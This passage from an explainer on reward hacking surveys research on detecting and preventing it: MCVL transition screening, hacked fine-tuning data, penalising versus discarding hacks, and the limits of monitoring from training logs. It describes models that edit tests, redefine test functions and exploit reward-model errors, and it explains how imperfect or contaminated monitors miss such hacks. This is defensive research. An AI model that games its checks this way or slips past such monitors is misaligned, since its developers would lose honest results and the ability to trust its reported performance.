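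Some simplified numbers show how the screen works. Suppose moving the box up earns 1 and moving it down costs 1. The honest policy moves the box up at every step, while the hacking policy alternates between the faulty cell and an arrow that moves the box down. With the experiment's settings of γ = 0.95 and n = 30, and ignoring the final Q-value, the scores are:

| Policy | Using observed rewards | Using a reward model from the safe version |
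|---|---|---|
| Honest | 15.7 | 15.7 |
| Hacking | 32.6 | −7.7 |

An ordinary learner maximises the observed rewards and learns to hack. MCVL uses the reward model, so it rejects the transition.

In a third version of the task, the bonus is at the top, where collecting it doesn't stop the box from going up. MCVL admitted every transition there and learned the best policy. A cruder rule that discarded every transition with a surprising reward lost useful information, and it never reached the best policy in the full version.

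### What the guarantee covers

Opryshko and colleagues proved that if each score is within ε of the policy's true expected return under the intended reward, MCVL rejects any transition that would lower the true return by more than 2ε and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. The factor of 2 arises because one score may be too high by ε while the other is too low by ε. For example, if ε = 1 and the true return is 10 without the transition and 7 with it, the scores are at least 9 and at most 8, so MCVL rejects the transition. If the true return with it were 8.5, MCVL might admit it.

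With an exact model of the environment and enough rollouts, ε is at most

ε_R (1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ) + γⁿ ε_Q

where ε_R and ε_Q are the largest errors in the reward model and the Q-values. With γ = 0.95 and n = 30, this is 15.7 ε_R + 0.21 ε_Q. Even if the Q-values were perfect, a reward-model error of 0.1 could let through a transition that lowers the return by about 3. The true gap is probably smaller, because both copies face the same scorer and starting states and many of the errors cancel.

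The guarantee applies to one transition at a time, so the harm from many admitted transitions could add up. It also doesn't apply to transitions that weren't tested because their rewards looked normal.

### Results on seven tasks

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four gridworlds and three simulated robots, with ten random seeds each. Besides Box Moving, the gridworlds were:

- a version of the rocks-and-diamonds task in which a switch makes each rock appear to be worth 10
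- a maze with a forbidden shortcut that costs the agent reward only when a supervisor is present
- a garden where stepping on a bucket makes every tomato look watered

The robot tasks also had false bonuses. For example, a robot arm earned a bonus of 50 for keeping its tip in one small region for 15 consecutive steps.

The ordinary learners hacked the reward, while MCVL ended up performing about as well as an *oracle*, an agent trained on the intended reward. On the robots, agents that stopped learning after the initial training did substantially worse, so MCVL did more than preserve a safe starting policy.

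MCVL had a lot of help in the tests. It scored the copies using the true rules of each environment, except in one extra Box Moving test, where a learned model worked as well. In the tomato garden, MCVL prevented hacking only when it used a model that tracked which tomatoes were really watered, which the deluded agent could not observe.

The screen also takes a lot of computation. A single check on the simulated four-legged robot takes 20,000 training updates and 200,000 simulated steps, so step 1 has to keep checks rare. Training time rose from 75 to 135 minutes for the arm (1.8 times as long), from 68 to 206 minutes for the four-legged robot (3.0 times) and from 65 to 272 minutes for a running robot (4.2 times).

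MCVL needs starting data without hacks, because otherwise the reward model cannot distinguish hacking from progress. In Box Moving, 300 training steps in the safe version were enough for all ten seeds, but without any such steps, MCVL did no better than the ordinary learner. The robots could start with data from random behaviour, which rarely triggered the false bonuses.

Opryshko and colleagues found that a much simpler method often worked as well. They froze the reward model after the initial training, used its predictions as the reward, and admitted every transition. This matched the oracle on five of the seven tasks. The frozen model had finished learning before the agent found the bonus, so the agent had nothing to gain from pursuing it.

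The clearest evidence for the screen itself therefore comes from one task, the maze with the supervisor. The frozen model led to hacking there, and nine of its ten runs scored below the worst oracle run. The comparison in the tomato garden is unfair because only MCVL had access to the truthful model. On the four-legged robot, the agent exploited the frozen model's errors in one run, and true performance collapsed while the predicted return rose to impossible levels. The Atari agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained on frozen reward models had far longer to find such errors, at 50 million steps compared with at most a million here.

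### How contaminated data hides manipulation

MCVL's reward model and values learn from the same buffer that they protect. If hacked transitions get in, they change how MCVL screens later transitions.

Opryshko and colleagues tried replacing the two copies with a comparison of the policy before and after a single gradient step, but this did not reliably prevent hacking. One step barely changes the policy until the learned values already give the hack a high value, and by then the reward model also scores it highly. Training the copies for hundreds or thousands of updates reveals the change in behaviour while the scorer is still uncorrupted.

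Judging by the simplified Box Moving numbers, contamination could also defeat the full method. If the reward model predicts the average recorded reward for the faulty cell, its prediction passes 2.9 once 58% of that cell's records contain the bonus. Hacking then scores higher than honest behaviour, so MCVL would admit more hacks. As the prediction approached 5, the rewards would no longer be surprising enough to trigger a check.

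Penalizing hacks can also make them harder to detect. In one test, the agent kept each rejected transition in the buffer but replaced its reward with a large negative one, which taught both copies to avoid the hack. The copy given a new hacked transition then behaved much like the other, so comparing them detected the harm less reliably. Discarding suspect transitions worked better than penalizing them.

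Discarding rejected transitions leaves gaps in the buffer, however. In early tests, MCVL sometimes detected one hacked transition but missed another later in the same episode. The buffer no longer contained a path from the start to the second transition, so the copies could not learn to reach it and their scores did not differ. Restarting the episode after each rejection avoids this.

MCVL also cannot detect a hack that its reward model already scores highly. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to collect boosts repeatedly instead of following the course. If a reward model has learned to reward collecting boosts, a policy that collects more of them gets a higher score and passes the screen.

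### Hacks in a language model's starting data

Before reinforcement learning, developers often fine-tune a language model on a stronger model's responses, keeping only those that pass an automatic test. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when some of those responses pass by cheating.

The task is to combine a set of numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model receives one file for its solution and another containing the test, and can edit both. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The intended reward is 1 only if the expression solves the original problem, which a program can check exactly.

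OpenAI's o4-mini produced 16,000 responses, of which 15,599 passed the test. Fewer than 200 of those (about 1.2%) were hacks that nobody had asked for, and the filter kept them while removing honest attempts that failed.

When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack. They then fine-tuned the other six on the filtered responses before reinforcement learning. Two of these, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, hacked in over 96% of cases, but Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked at all, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

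Khalifa and colleagues tested three small models with a fixed dataset of 2,000 responses, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Hacking started earlier when the share of hacks was higher. Qwen2.5-3B ended at a hacking rate of about 19% with the lowest share and about 50% with the two higher ones. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% with all three shares, but took longer when there were fewer hacks.

The cheating also spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, 38% of the solutions from Qwen2.5-7B that passed the visible tests did so by cheating, up from 3% before any training. A language model judged which solutions involved cheating, and its agreement with human reviewers was moderate to substantial.

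When every hacked response was removed before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B rarely hacked during reinforcement learning and solved about 78% of problems without hacking, more than with any other remedy. The filtering requires an exact check of correctness, but only once, on a fixed dataset.

Penalizing hacks during reinforcement learning requires only a way to detect tampering, which in this task means comparing the files before and after. Khalifa and colleagues tried rewards of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 for a hack instead of 1. All three kept hacking below 20% while honest performance continued to improve, and the largest penalty worked best. Telling the model not to modify the tests also reduced hacking but badly damaged honest performance.

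Even with the largest penalty, a hack earned more than an honest failure, which earned 0. In GRPO, this matters when the model cannot solve a problem. If one of eight responses is a hack and the rest fail, dividing by the standard deviation gives the hack the same advantage whether it earns 0.25 or 1. But if four responses are correct and four are penalized hacks, each hack has an advantage of −1. Partial penalties therefore work only if the model finds some honest solutions.

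### Penalising hacks or discarding them

A benchmark from late 2025 compared penalizing reward hacks with discarding them. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems in which it could redefine the function that ran the tests. Without protection, the trained model hacked the reward in 79% of its responses.

With a perfect detector, penalties reduced this to about 0% and discarding to 0.9%. Discarding removed only the responses that would have failed the real tests. Other responses solved the problem but still redefined the function, so training continued to reward redefining it.

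Penalties could fail with an imperfect detector. An ordinary wrong answer earned 0.5 for its format, while a hack earned 0.5 if the detector caught it and 3.5 if it didn't. If the detector missed one hack in ten, hacking earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average, more than an ordinary wrong answer. One run with such a detector learned to hack. Discarding suspected hacks was even riskier with a weak detector. When another language model judged the responses, two of three runs that used discarding learned to hack. Penalties with the same judge prevented this, but the model improved less at programming than it did with accurate detectors.

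These results favour penalising records of hacks, while those of Opryshko and colleagues favour discarding them. This is probably because MCVL detects hacks based on what its copies learn from the buffer, so penalised records interfere with detection. A file comparison does not depend on what the model has learned.

### Hacking without hacked examples

Removing every visible hack from the training data may not stop a model from learning to hack. Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of the listed test cases was wrong. They told it to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases for them, and it wrote special cases in 28% of its responses. They generated ten responses per problem, kept only the honest solutions, removed the instruction to pass the tests from the prompts, and fine-tuned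 the model on the result.

The model then hacked more often on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the instruction in the training prompt, the same honest responses made it hack less. Their final answers were correct, but their reasoning often showed the influence of the missing instruction. Half of the responses mentioned the test cases, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. Training may have taught the model to think about passing tests even when nobody told it to.

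The dataset had only 146 responses, but Azarbal checked many of them by hand and removed two or three hacks that the automatic judge had missed. Training on this data made GPT-4o hack more, but it made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started with high rates of hacking, hack less. In every model tested, however, removing the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it. The researchers did not train on the answers without the reasoning, which would have tested their explanation more directly.

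The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, and Azarbal and colleagues do not think the mechanism explains hacking in today's leading models. But the result shows that the same stored response can have opposite effects depending on the prompt stored with it. Azarbal and others later applied the mechanism in reverse, by generating responses with a prompt that discourages misbehaviour and training on them with a more permissive one.

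### What a training log can reveal

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that even a complete training log may not be enough to detect hacking. It assumes that the *verifier*, the program that accepts or rejects each response, accepts all correct responses and some wrong ones. The log contains every prompt, response, verdict, probability and gradient, but no other information about correctness.

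A verifier can give the same verdicts in two cases, one where every response it accepts is correct and one where some are wrong. The model then trains the same way in both cases and produces logs with the same statistics. A monitor that uses only the log must therefore raise false alarms in the first case as often as it detects hacks in the second. For the same reason, no method that uses only the log can be guaranteed to make hacks rarer without also making correct responses rarer.

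The proof covers logs whose only evidence of correctness is the original verdict, and it shows that storing more of those verdicts does not help. In practice, a reviewer who understands the task has other evidence. For example, a stored response that rewrites its test file looks suspicious to a programmer even if the verifier accepted it.

Independent checks can reduce reward hacking. Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence, with a verifier that checked only the last two. After ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers checked a random quarter of the accepted responses during training and used the results to correct the updates, 95.2% were correct. Checking all of them raised this to 97.2%. These checks were always right, but human reviewers would make mistakes.

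The right measurement can also reveal a hack that the reward misses. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), models learned to explain decisions by citing the features responsible. The verifier checked only whether the cited features were sufficient, so it could not detect unnecessary ones, and one response late in training cited eight features when three were enough. The explanations stayed an unremarkable length, but the number of citations had clearly changed within the first third of training.

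Contamination can also make hacks harder for a reviewer to recognise. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested how well language models could find hacks in 517 programming sessions. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% on detection when it saw each session alone and 63% when it could compare several. All the models were better at identifying the type of hack when 90% of the sessions in a group were honest than when only 25% were. Hacks may look like normal behaviour if they make up most of a buffer.

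### What to store for a later check

No published experiment seems to have tested which records allow investigators to reconstruct a past manipulation. The table is an inference from the failures described above and from failures involving stale rewards and faulty training code.

| What to store | What it would allow |
|---|---|
| The prompt that produced the response, and the training prompt if different | Finding instructions that influenced the response but are missing from the training data |
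| The full response, including reasoning, and all files before and after | Finding edits to tests, and scoring the response again with a better grader |
| The original reward and the version of the grader, separate from any new label | Distinguishing an outdated reward from a false one |
| The whole group of responses, or the whole episode | Recomputing advantages, comparing suspect behaviour with normal behaviour, and tracing how the agent reached it |
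| Rejected and penalised records, outside the training buffer | Measuring how common hacks were and looking for similar ones that passed |
| Which records each update used, and with what weight | Finding out whether a hack could have influenced the model |
| Independent checks of a random sample of accepted responses | Estimating how many accepted responses were wrong |

Fingerprints of these records would also show whether an outsider had changed them since.

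The independent checks need to cover enough responses to find rare hacks. In the Countdown-Code data, where 1.2% of the accepted responses were hacks, a random sample of 100 would have contained no hacks about 30% of the time, and a sample of 250 about 5% of the time.
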